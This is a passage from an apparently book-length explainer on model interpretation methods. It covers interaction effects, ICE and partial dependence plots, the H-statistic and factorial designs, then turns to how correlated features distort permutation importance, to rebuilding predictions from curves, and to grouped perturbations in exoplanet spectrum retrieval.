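Oh tested the labels on models trained on data with known rules. The labels were right in 74% of redundant cases and 76% of gated ones, whereas a method that used only a feature's own effect and its interaction value never distinguished the two. The labelling rule did about as well when Oh applied it to Shapley-based interaction values and included the contribution of the remaining features. So the improvement comes from including that contribution rather than from Oh's way of estimating it.

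The labels depend on a threshold for the smallest effect that counts. With a very low threshold, the labels for the trained models matched those for the true functions in 60% to 70% of cases, compared with 95% with Oh's default. Oh also didn't test whether the labels help people understand a prediction.

Interaction effects do add information to a single score, though. In a model of wine quality, alcohol had almost the same SHAP value for two wines, 0.170 and 0.175, but its interaction effect was 0.008 for the first and 0.078 for the second. Alcohol's contribution to the prediction was therefore almost independent of the first wine's other properties, but depended much more on those of the second.

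### A flat average that hides steep curves

Goldstein and colleagues showed how opposite curves can cancel in an average, as in the earlier two-feature example, with 1,000 simulated rows from the formula

Y = 0.2X₁ − 5X₂ + 10X₂ × [X₃ ≥ 0] + noise

The bracket is 1 if X₃ is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. The three features are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. If X₃ is negative, only −5X₂ remains, and Y falls by 5 for each unit increase in X₂. Otherwise, the terms add up to +5X₂, and Y rises by 5.

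About half of the rows belong to each group. If a share s of them has X₃ ≥ 0, the average curve has the slope

5s − 5(1 − s) = 10s − 5

which is 0 when s is one half and only 0.2 when s is 52%. Goldstein and colleagues fitted a gradient boosting model to the rows, and its partial dependence on X₂ was indeed nearly flat. The individual curves formed two groups of roughly straight lines, one rising and one falling.

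In the formula, X₂ can change the outcome by 10 between its lowest and highest values, while X₁ can change it by only 0.4. But the average curve for X₂ is flat, so an analyst who looked only at the average curves would probably rank X₁ above X₂. The average curve for X₃ is also flat, because increasing X₃ past 0 raises the outcome when X₂ is positive and lowers it when X₂ is negative.

Goldstein and colleagues plot the slopes of the individual curves to find where an interaction occurs. If a feature doesn't interact with the others, all its slope curves coincide. The slope curves for X₃ differed widely only between about −0.025 and 0.025, around the threshold in the formula.

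The same pattern appeared in data from a clinical trial for depression. Goldstein and colleagues modelled the symptoms of 156 patients after 15 weeks of either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine, using the treatment and 37 other features. On average, switching the treatment made no difference to the predicted score, but for individual patients it changed the prediction by between −3 and +3 points, a range almost a fifth of the spread of the observed scores. The model generally predicted better results with therapy for married patients and with paroxetine for unmarried ones.

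A doctor who saw only the flat average might conclude that the choice of treatment doesn't matter. But 156 patients are few for a model with so many features, and curves can cross because of noise. Goldstein and colleagues therefore simulated data in which the treatment had the same effect on everyone, refitted the model, and repeated this to produce 19 plots. The real plot stood out clearly among them. If there were no interaction, a viewer would have only a 1 in 20 chance of picking it out. This supports an interaction of some kind, but it doesn't test the specific difference between married and unmarried patients.

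### Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic

Looking at curves becomes impractical when there are many features. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, proposed a number that summarises an interaction over a whole dataset. It uses partial dependence for two features at once: for each pair of values, the analyst enters both into every row and averages the predictions. If PD_jk is this joint average, PD_j and PD_k are the single-feature averages, and each has been shifted to have a mean of zero, then

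H²_jk = Σ [PD_jk − PD_j − PD_k]² / Σ PD_jk²

with both sums running over the rows of the data. The numerator measures the part of the joint effect that the two separate effects fail to reproduce. H² is 0 if the two features don't interact.

If the four combinations of smoking and BMI are equally common in the toy model of charges, the average prediction is 10,950. Predictions for smokers average 7,000 above this average, and those for non-smokers 7,000 below it. For BMI, the corresponding difference is 3,250.

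| | Joint effect | Smoking + BMI effects | Left over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-smoker, BMI 27 | −7,250 | −10,250 | +3,000 |
| Non-smoker, BMI 32 | −6,750 | −3,750 | −3,000 |
| Smoker, BMI 27 | +750 | +3,750 | −3,000 |
| Smoker, BMI 32 | +13,250 | +10,250 | +3,000 |

The squares of the values in the last column add up to 36 million, and those in the first column add up to 274.25 million, so H² is about 0.13. The leftover at each corner is plus or minus 3,000, a quarter of the four-corner difference of 12,000, and the sign alternates from corner to corner.

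In the formula that Goldstein and colleagues used, H² for X₂ and X₃ is 1 because both single-feature averages are flat, so the whole joint effect is interaction. H² for X₁ and X₂ is 0.

Friedman and Popescu also give a version of H² that measures how much one feature interacts with all the others together, which helps to decide which pairs to check. They warn that a high H² doesn't make an interaction important. A pair of features with almost no effect on the predictions can still have an H² near 1 if that small effect comes from interaction. Dividing the variation due to the interaction by the total variation of the model's predictions instead gives a better idea of how much the interaction matters.

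The statistic describes the model, and a model can contain interactions that don't exist in the process that produced the data. Suppose that charges depend only on the square of BMI, and that the data also include waist size in units that make it nearly equal to BMI. Then BMI × BMI and BMI × waist are almost the same for every person. As with models A and B for the flats, a model could fit the data equally well with either term, but only a model that uses BMI × waist has an interaction.

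Chance can also produce an apparent interaction. To judge whether an H² is large, Friedman and Popescu fit an additive model, shuffle its errors among the rows, and add them back to its predictions. The resulting artificial data keep the original feature values but contain no true interaction. They train the full model on many such datasets and compare the real H² with the H² values from these models.

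Oh tested H² on simulated data with eight features, where the interacting pairs were known, and measured its precision. If the data contained two true pairs, for example, precision was the share of the two highest-ranked pairs that were correct. Precision was perfect for the true functions and for random forests, but 0.54 for XGBoost, a gradient boosting program, and 0.15 for a neural network.

In those same models, Oh's own method and a Shapley-based one, with their scores averaged over individual predictions, ranked the true interacting pairs first in every case. H² may have failed because of the denominator that Friedman and Popescu warned about, since slight irregularities in a model's response to irrelevant features can produce a large ratio. H² was also slow, taking about 110 seconds per random forest.

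### Fisher's fields and the corners of a cube

Experimenters faced this problem long before there were trained models to explain. Parolini's (2015) history of the agricultural research station at Rothamsted in England describes how the use of statistical methods there led to a preference for factorial designs over "one-question trials". In *The arrangement of field experiments* (1926), the statistician Ronald Fisher, an early advocate of factorial experiments, set out principles for making field trials more precise and estimating their error properly.

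A factorial experiment includes every combination of the factors. Suppose a farmer has twelve plots and wants to test two fertilisers. A one-at-a-time design might leave four plots untreated, put the first fertiliser on four, and put the second on the remaining four. Each effect is then measured by comparing four plots with four others. A factorial design uses three plots for each of the four combinations: neither fertiliser, the first, the second, and both. All twelve plots help to measure the effect of each fertiliser, because six plots have it and six don't.

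If the yield of a single plot varies at random with variance σ², the estimated effect has a variance of

σ²/4 + σ²/4 = σ²/2

in the first design and σ²/6 + σ²/6 = σ²/3 in the second. To match that precision, the one-at-a-time design would need eighteen plots instead of twelve.

The factorial design also includes plots with both fertilisers, which the farmer needs to calculate the four-corner difference. That difference is harder to measure than a single effect because it combines four averages of three plots each, which gives it a variance of 4σ²/3, four times that of a single effect. If the fertilisers interact, the factorial estimate for one of them averages its effect over plots with and without the other, which may not be what a farmer who uses only one fertiliser wants to know.

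Trained models usually have no such random variation, so Fisher's concern with precision mostly doesn't apply, but the missing combination of features is still a problem. In the toy model, that combination is obesity and smoking, for which the model predicts charges of 24,200 dollars.

The share of combinations that one-at-a-time changes leave out grows quickly with the number of features. Saltelli and Annoni (2010) made this argument geometrically in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, and Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) restated it in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*. If three features are each scaled to run from 0 to 1, their possible combinations fill a cube. An analyst who starts from the middle each time and changes one feature by up to one half can reach the centres of the cube's faces but not its corners.

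Every point on these paths lies inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. With k features, the ball's share of the cube is

π^(k/2) / [2^k × Γ(k/2 + 1)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The share is 79% for two features, 52% for three, 16% for five and 0.25% for ten. Hence the claim that with ten features, a one-at-a-time analysis leaves more than 99.75% of the space unexplored. Saltelli and colleagues note that it doesn't even explore the ball, only a cross of straight lines within it.

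The geometry shows how much room there is for an interaction to go unnoticed. It doesn't show whether there is one, and the percentage doesn't measure how much the analyst gets wrong. Lines have zero volume, and so does any finite set of test points, however well spread out. For an additive model, the cross is enough even with a thousand features, and when features are dependent, many of the corners are unrealistic combinations of feature values.

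UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016) gives the example of a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only at particular combinations of its inputs. An analyst who changes one input at a time would never see the explosion. According to the article, about 96% of sensitivity analyses published in 2014 failed to combine the inputs properly.

Saltelli and colleagues offer several reasons why modellers carry on in this way. A change in the output has an obvious cause if only one input has changed. Modellers also tend to trust their starting point, and moving many inputs at once makes it more likely that the model will crash. (The authors count this last point in favour of moving them together, because it exposes errors.)

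Saltelli and colleagues' criticism applies fully to a single ceteris paribus curve, such as Henry's on the Titanic, but less to an ICE plot. Each curve in an ICE plot still changes only one feature, but the curves start from different rows, so they cross the feature space in many places. Saltelli and colleagues themselves count methods that measure one-at-a-time changes at many points as global. An ICE plot for smoking would include people with BMIs of 27 and 32, so it would show that smoking has different effects at those BMIs.

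### Plotting two features, and the limits of going further

The direct remedy is to vary both features together and plot the prediction over a grid of their values. Asashiba and colleagues list three common ways to draw the result: a surface, a contour plot whose lines join points with equal predictions, and a heatmap in which colour shows the prediction. As with single curves, the analyst can make the plot for one person or average it over the data.

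For the toy model, the plot would show charges rising gently with BMI among non-smokers and jumping at a BMI of 30 among smokers. For the formula with the flat average, it would show the outcome rising with X₂ on one side of X₃ = 0 and falling on the other.

Strong separate effects can make an interaction hard to see in such a plot. In the toy model, the joint effect ranges from −7,250 to +13,250, but the interaction contributes only 3,000 in either direction. Subtracting the single-feature averages, as in the H-statistic, leaves a plot of the interaction alone. Both plots are usually worth looking at, since the second no longer shows what the model predicts.

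Adding a second feature requires many more predictions. With 20 grid values per feature and the 1,338 people in the insurance data, an average curve for one feature takes 26,760 predictions. A plot for two features takes 535,200, and the same calculation for three takes about 10.7 million.

A two-feature average can still hide an interaction with a third feature. Suppose obesity adds 12,000 dollars to the effect of smoking only for people over 50. The four-corner difference is 12,000 dollars for a 60-year-old and 0 for a 40-year-old. Subtracting one from the other gives a difference over eight corners, which measures the three-way interaction. In an extreme case, a model returns 1 when the product of three features is positive and 0 otherwise. If the features vary independently and evenly around 0, the two-feature average is flat for every pair.

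As the number of features grows, there are soon too many combinations to inspect a plot of each. Enouen and Liu (2022) point out in *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection* that 30 features form 435 pairs. The same features also form 4,060 groups of three and more than a billion subsets in total. Even three features are hard to show in a plot on paper.

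Enouen and Liu narrow the search by building up from smaller groups of features. Their algorithm considers a group of three, for example, only if enough of the pairs within it show strong interactions. They then train a neural network that adds up separate functions of the selected groups.

Results from a set of hospital records with 30 features suggest that going beyond pairs can bring very little improvement. The models were scored on how well they ranked positive cases above negative ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.848 with single features only, 0.855 with pairs, and 0.856 with groups of up to three or up to five. An ordinary neural network, free to combine all the features, scored 0.844. But the best group size varied between datasets, so two features won't always be enough.

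Oh instead ranks the features by how strongly each interacts with all the others combined, and then computes pairwise differences only among the top twelve. With 50 features, that is 66 pairs instead of 1,225. In simulations with 50 features and five interacting pairs, this method found about 71% of the pairs, as many as the full search, in 4 seconds instead of 41. The ranking kept all ten interacting features, even when there were 200 features in total, so the missed pairs were lost in the second step, where weak interactions are hard to separate from noise.

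## Simulated data with a known correlation: curves through cases that never occur

Suppose a dataset has two features, x₁ and x₂, which lie between 0 and 1 and are equal in every row. Take four models and change x₁ from 0.2 to 1 while holding x₂ at 0.2:

| Model | Prediction at (0.2, 0.2) | Prediction at (1, 0.2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2x₁ | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 2x₂ | 0.4 | 0.4 |
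| x₁ + x₂ + 5(x₁ − x₂)² | 0.4 | 4.4 |

The four models make the same prediction for every row of the data, because x₁ = x₂ makes the squared term zero and the rest equal to 2x₁. They therefore have the same errors on the training data, held-out data and any other data where x₁ = x₂. Their ceteris paribus curves start from the same point but end far apart.

For any number c, the model x₁ + x₂ + c(x₁ − x₂)² fits the data equally well and predicts 1.2 + 0.64c at (1, 0.2), so we can get any prediction there by choosing c. If two features are always equal in the data, the data determine a row's curve only at the row's own value.

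The fitting method determines which of the models ax₁ + bx₂ with a + b = 2 the result approximates. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared coefficients, which is smallest among these models when both coefficients are 1, so with a light penalty it gives a model close to x₁ + x₂. A decision tree that always takes the first of two equally good features splits only on x₁ and approximates 2x₁. Swapping the two columns before training makes the same program approximate 2x₂.

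Averaging over many rows doesn't help, because nearly all the predictions averaged at each point of the curve are for rows that can't occur. If the features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the fourth model's partial dependence on x₁ is 2.17 at 0, 1.42 at 0.5 and 3.17 at 1, while its predictions for real rows with those values are 0, 1 and 2.

### Shuffling one of two correlated columns

Features in real data are seldom exactly equal, so a few rows usually show what happens when they differ. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, examined how much such rows help, using simulated data with a known correlation and a known right answer.

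Their main subject is permutation importance, a score that Leo Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001. The analyst shuffles one column of the data, runs the model again without retraining it, and measures how much the error grows:

VI_j = Σ [L(yᵢ, f(row i with a shuffled value of feature j)) − L(yᵢ, f(row i))]

Here yᵢ is the true outcome and L is a measure of error, such as the squared difference. Each shuffled row keeps all its entries except one, so it is a point on that row's ceteris paribus curve. Any problem with the curve at that point also affects the score. For example, if a model uses both gender and pregnancy status, shuffling pregnancy status tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

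Hooker and colleagues generated outcomes from ten features with the formula

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise

Every feature is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and all are independent except x₁ and x₂. To correlate these two, the simulation draws a pair of normally distributed numbers with correlation ρ and converts each to its percentile.

With ρ = 0.9, a row with x₁ = 0.2 usually has an x₂ between about 0.05 and 0.55. Fewer than two such rows in a million have an x₂ above 0.9, but after shuffling, one in ten does.

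Hooker and colleagues fitted a random forest, a small neural network and a linear regression to 2,000 rows, repeated this 50 times, and ranked the features by importance. When all the features were independent, the ranking was the same for all three types of model and matched the coefficients in the formula. With ρ = 0.9, x₁ and x₂ ranked above x₃, x₄ and x₅ in the forest and the network, although all five have the same coefficient. They often ranked above x₉ too, which has a larger coefficient.

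The linear regression kept the correct order. For a linear model fitted by least squares, the expected importance of feature j is

2β̂ⱼ² × Σ (xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ)²

where β̂ⱼ is the fitted coefficient and x̄ⱼ the feature's mean. The correlation with other features doesn't appear in this expression.

The distortion in the forest and the network occurs even though the formula behind the data is additive. Unrealistic rows do little harm when the model being explained is additive, but a flexible model fitted to additive data is only roughly additive where there was training data, and may not be additive at all elsewhere. According to Hooker and colleagues, large distortions therefore require both correlated features and a flexible fitting method, a combination that is very common in practice.

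In a second experiment, they lowered the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ to 0.8 and varied both the correlation and the number of rows. The two features should have tied with x₈ at an average rank of 4, where rank 1 is the least important. With few rows, even a modest correlation lifted them above x₃, x₄ and x₅. More data corrected this when the correlation was weak. When the correlation was strong, their rank fell as the number of rows grew to 5,000, but never below 5.

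Such errors matter if an analyst uses the scores to decide which features to keep. An analyst who repeatedly removes the lowest-scoring feature might keep x₁ and x₂, which largely duplicate each other, and discard a feature that contributes more.

### How a forest fills an empty corner

To find the cause, Hooker and colleagues reduced the problem to two features with a correlation of 0.9 and let the outcome depend only on the first:

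y = x₁ + noise

An ideal model would ignore x₂. A forest trained on 200 such rows nearly did so where there were data, but its predictions depended on both features in the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low.

The trees sort such a row into very different groups, as they did when Henry was entered as a deckhand. Each tree here predicts the average outcome of the training rows in the group where the row lands. For example, changing x₂ to 0.1 in the row (0.9, 0.9), which has an outcome near 0.9, gives (0.9, 0.1). A tree that has split mainly on x₁ puts this altered row among rows with high values of x₁ and still predicts about 0.9. Another tree may have split mainly on x₂, which works nearly as well on real rows because the two features are so similar. That tree puts the altered row among rows with low values of both features and predicts about 0.1.

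If the forest contained equal numbers of both kinds of tree, its prediction would drop from 0.9 to 0.5 when x₂ changes. The outcome doesn't depend on x₂, but an analyst who saw the prediction drop might conclude that it does.

Hooker and colleagues trained 100 neural networks on data from the same formula and found that predictions varied much more between networks in the empty corners than near the data. They suspect an effect like the wild swings of a high-degree polynomial beyond its last data point. An analyst usually has only one network, so a steep stretch of curve in such a region may be an accident of that training run.

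The individual curves matched the true relationship reasonably well within the range covered by the data, but could differ greatly from it elsewhere.

### What retraining measures instead

Every alternative that Hooker and colleagues recommend needs at least one more model, and the subtitle of their work includes the phrase "There Is No Free Variable Importance". One option is to draw the feature's new value only from values that are plausible given the rest of the row, which requires a model of how the features depend on one another. Another is to remove or shuffle the feature, retrain the prediction model, and measure how much accuracy falls. They consider it best to combine the two by drawing plausible values and then retraining.

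A random forest predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature looked important under the standard permutation score but quite unimportant after retraining. An analyst who relied on the standard score might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which could have made later models worse.

But for a linear model, the retraining score is roughly proportional to βⱼ² times the variation in feature j that the other features can't predict. With ρ = 0.9, about a fifth of the variation in x₁ is left once x₂ is known, so the score of x₁ is about a fifth of the score of x₃, even though their coefficients are equal. This makes the score useful for deciding whether to keep collecting x₁, but a poor measure of how strongly the existing model responds to x₁.

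The retraining score fails in the example that opened this section. When x₁ and x₂ are always equal, a model retrained without one can use the other, so both score zero even though together they determine the outcome completely. Hooker and colleagues therefore advise removing correlated features in pairs as well as one at a time.

Shuffling a feature before retraining can also make irrelevant features look important. Hooker and colleagues added noise features to their data, each with a correlation of 0.7 to one of the ten original features. The noise features carry no information about the outcome beyond what the originals provide, so a test at the 5% level should declare them important about 5% of the time. With shuffled replacements, the test declared them important far more often in many settings, especially when there were many noise features. The rate stayed close to 5% when the replacements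 were drawn from the correct conditional distribution.

There is less to recommend for curves. An analyst can draw each line solid over the plausible range and dashed elsewhere, but with real data that range has to be estimated. Hooker and colleagues knew it because they had simulated their data. They also warn against averaging only the solid parts. For example, the model 2x₂ ignores x₁, so every line is flat. But only rows with a high x₂ have a solid line at high values of x₁, so the average of the solid parts would rise with x₁.

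The standard permutation score is still widely used. In *TRIP*, Foote and Krizanc (2025) develop a statistical test that detects when extrapolation has made permutation scores unreliable. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) propose three replacements that restrict which values a feature may take, and report that these reduce or eliminate extrapolation.

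### Rebuilding the predictions from the curves

Hooker and colleagues compare explanations with a formula they wrote themselves. For a model trained on real data there is no such formula, but one can still ask whether its curves describe its behaviour on real rows. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, test this by trying to rebuild the predictions from the explanation. For a row the explanation hasn't used, they read off the height of each partial dependence curve at the row's own value, measured from the curve's average, and add these heights to the mean prediction:

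f_add(x) = E[f] + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + … + c_p(x_p)

The score is R², which is 1 if the sum reproduces the model's predictions exactly, 0 if it does only as well as their mean, and negative if it does worse.

Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the features are independent, no other sum of single-feature curves comes closer to the model in mean squared error. The argument is short. Let d = f − f_add be what the sum misses. When the features are independent, the rows with xⱼ = z have the same mix of other features as the data as a whole. The partial dependence at z is then simply the average prediction for those rows, and the other curves average to zero over them. So d averages to zero at every value of every single feature, which makes it uncorrelated with any function of one feature and with any sum of such functions. For any other additive model g, it follows that

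E[(f − g)²] = E[d²] + E[(f_add − g)²]

The last term can't be negative, so g can't do better than f_add. Anything the partial dependence curves miss is interaction, which no set of single-feature curves could capture.

The proof fails when features are dependent, because partial dependence at z is then no longer the average prediction for real rows with xⱼ = z. The fourth model from the beginning of this section is an extreme case. On real rows it equals 2x₁, so a straight line would describe it perfectly. But its two partial dependence curves add up to 1.67, 0.17 and 3.67 for rows where the model predicts 0, 1 and 2. If the features are evenly spread, R² is −0.67, so the mean prediction would summarize the model better than the curves do.

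Selbæk and Hammer measured this effect on simulated datasets of 2,000 rows and eight features. Every pair of features had the same correlation, which they set to 0.30, 0.60 and 0.85 in turn. They built the outcome from an additive part and an interaction part, weighted so that interactions would account for 20% of the signal's variance if the features were independent. They trained four types of model and checked how much the rebuilt predictions improved when each curve could be rescaled by a constant factor.

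By their proof, stretching can't help when features are independent. On simulated data without correlation, it changed R² by less than half a percent for three of the model types, however strong the interactions were, and made the random forest's score slightly worse. The benefit was roughly 1% to 2% at a correlation of 0.30 and 4% to 18% at 0.60. These are the results at 0.85:

| Model | R² from the curves as drawn | R² after stretching |
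| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient boosting | 0.885 | 0.95 |
| Random forest | 0.905 | 0.94 |
| Neural network | 0.541 | 0.81 |
| Support vector machine | 0.623 | 0.80 |

The curves as drawn still reproduce most of the variation in the predictions for the two kinds of tree ensemble, but they miss a large part of it for the neural network and the support vector machine.

Selbæk and Hammer suggest that the gap comes from how the models extrapolate. A tree can only return averages of outcomes in its training data, so its predictions for unrealistic rows stay within the usual range, while the two smooth models can return values much too high or too low. Stretching a curve corrects this kind of error. The explanation is plausible and fits what Hooker and colleagues saw in their forests and networks, but Selbæk and Hammer say they haven't tested it, which would require comparing partial dependence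 computed on realistic rows with partial dependence computed on unrealistic ones.

The rebuilding test checks only the sum of the curves, so a high score doesn't show that each curve is right, although a low score does show that something is wrong with them. If x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal in real rows, moving part of the effect from one curve to the other leaves the sum almost unchanged. For instance, on the data at the start of this section, the curves of x₁ + x₂ would reproduce the predictions of 2x₁ perfectly, yet both curves would misrepresent the model. The high scores for forests are therefore consistent with the inflated importances in the previous experiment.

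The size of the loss on real data is less clear. Selbæk and Hammer estimate that leaving the curves unstretched loses 1% to 2% of R² at correlations typical of real tables. Yet on their 13 real datasets, stretching raised the average R² for partial dependence by much more, from 0.702 to 0.805. Some of this gain may have causes other than dependence, since a coarse grid or a noisy curve can also distort the scale.

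They also left out one dataset, on which the partial dependence curves of a support vector machine did so badly that this result dominated every average. They acknowledge that it was the clearest real example of the failure their theory predicts.

The comparison with SHAP supports the same conclusion. Selbæk and Hammer turned SHAP values into curves by averaging them over rows with similar values of a feature. These curves did 0.005 worse than partial dependence on the simulated data with independent features, but 0.096 better on the real datasets.

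### Rows that look plausible in pairs

An analyst can catch some unrealistic rows by checking each altered value against the other features one at a time. *Ceteris Paribus Plots* gives the example of a bicycle rental model, where raising a winter day's temperature to 30 degrees Celsius produces a row that the analyst could rule out by comparing temperature with season.

The earlier penguin example, from the same chapter, would pass such a check. The penguin is the lightest Gentoo in the data. Penguins of other species weigh as little and have deeper bills, and heavier Gentoos also have deeper bills, so the altered row stands out only when species, weight and bill depth are checked together.

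A small invented example shows how completely pairwise checks can fail. Suppose three features are each 0 or 1, and the third is 1 exactly when the first two differ. The data then contain four kinds of row, which we can take to be equally common:

(0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0)

For any two of the features, all four combinations of 0 and 1 occur equally often, and every correlation is zero. The features would therefore look independent in pairwise plots and in a table of correlations. But changing any single entry of any row produces a combination that never occurs, so every ceteris paribus comparison on these data ends at an unrealistic row.

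Checking all the features together soon requires too much data. Ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 combinations, so a dataset of ordinary size may lack many realistic ones by chance. The analyst then needs a model of which combinations are plausible, and that model can be wrong too.

### When behaviour on unrealistic rows matters

A model's accuracy on real data does not limit what it predicts for unrealistic rows, and those predictions can make its explanation look better than its behaviour on real rows justifies.

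A defender of ceteris paribus curves can reply that behaviour on unrealistic rows is still behaviour of the model. The fourth model returns 4.4 at (1, 0.2), and a curve that passes through 4.4 there describes it correctly. Hooker and colleagues accept that describing the model is a legitimate aim. They call this a "model audit", which takes the model as fixed and summarises what it does. Their own question is what can be learned from the fitted model about the relationship in the data, and their objection to permutation scores concerns that question. Retraining would be inappropriate in an audit, because the auditor would then be examining a different model.

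The reply is strongest when the unrealistic rows could later occur. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are the readings of two thermometers in the same boiler, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They agree in all the records because both thermometers have always worked. Then the first sticks at 1 while the boiler's scaled temperature is 0.2. The correct output is still 0.4, but the four models return 2.0, 1.2, 0.4 and 4.4.

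A ceteris paribus curve shows this difference before either thermometer fails, which no test on the old records could have done. It would also show that 2x₂ isn't a safe choice in general, because its error when the second thermometer sticks is as large as the error of 2x₁ when the first one sticks. The error of x₁ + x₂ is half as large, whichever thermometer sticks.

The same goes for typing errors, populations that change after training, and people who can alter one entry in their own record to get a better result. It also applies if the auditor wants to know whether a model uses a certain column at all, as with the room count in the two flat models.

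If the model will never receive the unrealistic rows, its response to them has little practical importance, however accurately a curve describes it. A hospital comparing predicted costs for its pregnant and non-pregnant patients learns nothing from predictions for pregnant men, unless its records mistakenly include such cases.

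## Exoplanet spectra: letting related features move together

When a planet passes in front of its star, it blocks a small share of the starlight. The share is slightly larger at wavelengths that the gases in the planet's atmosphere absorb, so astronomers can work out what the atmosphere contains by measuring this share at many wavelengths. The spectrum is a list of these measurements, one for each narrow range of wavelengths, or bin. A model uses the measurements as features to estimate the amount of each gas.

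A single gas affects many wavelength bins at once. *Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes*, by Jools Clarke, Kai Hou Yip and Nikolaos Nikolaou, gives the example of the bin at 4.3 micrometres, where carbon dioxide absorbs strongly. A very high value there can arise only if carbon dioxide dominates the atmosphere, and then the bins at 4.2 and 4.4 micrometres are high as well. An analyst who raises only the 4.3-micrometre bin therefore creates a spectrum that no atmosphere could produce.

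### Changing neighbouring wavelengths together

Clarke and colleagues spread the change over the neighbouring bins. Let λ_m be the wavelength of the central bin, σ_m its measurement error and ξ the size of the change in units of that error. A bin at wavelength λ_j then changes by

ξ × σ_m × exp(−4 ln 2 × (λ_j − λ_m)² / ε²)

This is a bell curve, or Gaussian, and ε is its width at half its height. Clarke and colleagues set ε to 0.1 micrometres, close to the 0.101 that best fitted the correlations between bins in simulated spectra. With ξ = 3, the central bin rises by three times its error, bins 0.05 micrometres away rise half as much, and bins 0.1 micrometres away rise a sixteenth as much, so the bins at 4.2 and 4.4 micrometres still barely move. The altered spectrum is smoother than one with a single raised bin, but Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that it may still be physically impossible.

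They first tried the method on TauREx-III, an established program that isn't a trained model. It simulates the spectra of many possible atmospheres and finds the ones that fit the observation. The simulations follow known physics, but no explicit formula leads from a spectrum back to the gases, so finding out which bins matter still means changing the input and rerunning the program. Starting with TauREx-III helps because the physics gives an independent idea of what the answer should be.

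The first planet, HD 209458 b, has a spectrum of 18 bins. Clarke and colleagues changed each bin by six different amounts, once on its own and once with its neighbours, which took 108 runs per method. On average, the best-fitting simulated spectrum reproduced 33% of a single-bin change and 76% of a grouped one. The program can't find an atmosphere that accounts for most of the rise in a single bin, so it treats most of that rise as noise.

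The single-bin responses were also erratic. In 16 of the 18 bins, the estimated amount of water changed direction at least twice as the bin's value increased. With grouped changes, this happened in 7 of the 18.

Under the grouped changes, the estimate of water depended most on wavelengths between 1.27 and 1.32 micrometres, although water absorbs most strongly around 1.4. This is because the program can fit the 1.4-micrometre band equally well with different combinations of water and cloud height, so the gap between the water bands determines the estimate. As a check, Clarke and colleagues took simulated atmospheres that all fit the observation and correlated the depth of each bin with the amount of water. These correlations agreed well with the importance of the bins (r = 0.82). The agreement was poorer for methane, but this spectrum hardly constrains methane.

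On the second planet, HAT-P-26 b, they raised the spectrum around 4.29 micrometres, the core of a carbon dioxide band, by three times the error. The estimate of carbon dioxide fell by a factor of about 13 and that of water by a factor of about 16. Both gases make the atmosphere heavier, and a heavier atmosphere is more compressed and blocks less light. The program therefore fitted the raised band with a lighter, slightly warmer atmosphere that extends further from the planet. Changing only the single bin moved the estimates in the same direction but much less, so here the grouped method made the response clearer but didn't reverse it.

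A neural network trained on simulated spectra of HAT-P-26 b also lowered its estimate of water when the band rose. Mapping its response to every bin took 6,001 estimates and less than three seconds, whereas TauREx-III would have needed about four and a half years.

When bins are grouped, the analyst can no longer tell which bin within the group matters, and a wider group locates the important wavelengths less precisely. The bell curve also covers only neighbouring wavelengths. Sulphur dioxide absorbs at both 3.65 and 4.04 micrometres, but a change centred on one of these bands leaves the other unchanged. Weights based on the full table of correlations could change both.

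### Matching rows and plausible replacements

Astronomers know a good deal about which wavelengths belong together. With insurance records or house prices, an analyst usually has to find this out from the data, and the simplest way is to use only rows that already have the feature value of interest. For two features, this gives the curve

M(z) = E[f(X₁, X₂) | X₁ = z]

which one estimates by averaging the predictions for rows whose x₁ is close to z. The rows are real, so there is no extrapolation.

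The drawback is that the curve also includes the effects of features that vary with x₁. For example, the earlier comparison of typical two-room and three-room flats gave 70 even for the model that ignores the number of rooms. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) compares this to omitted-variable bias in regression, where a variable gets credit for the effect of a correlated one that the analyst left out.

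Conditional replacement, one of the remedies that Hooker and colleagues recommend, also respects the dependence, but it lets the analyst alter individual rows. Besides drawing a new x₁ that is plausible given x₂, one can keep x₁, draw x₂ from its distribution given x₁, and average the predictions. This shows what the model predicts when only x₁ is known. (Doing this for every z gives M(z) again.)

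The hard part is estimating that distribution. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, list several ways to do it. One can use only the matching rows in the data, but even a large dataset may contain no match for a perfectly plausible combination. One can also count similar rows as matches, train a neural network to generate plausible values, or assume that the features are normally distributed. With means μ, standard deviations σ and correlation ρ, the normal assumption gives

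E[X₂ | X₁ = z] = μ₂ + ρ × (σ₂/σ₁) × (z − μ₁)

For instance, suppose flats have an average area of 70 square metres, with a standard deviation of 20, and an average of 3 rooms, with a standard deviation of 1. If the correlation between area and number of rooms is 0.8, a flat of 90 square metres is expected to have 3.8 rooms.

If x₁ and x₂ are always equal, conditional replacement can't change x₁, because the only plausible value is the one already in the row. But the two features can still be changed together. Moving both from 0.2 to 1 raises the prediction from 0.4 to 2 in all four of the earlier models that agree on the data. The data support this result, but it doesn't divide the effect between the two features.

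### Accumulated local effects

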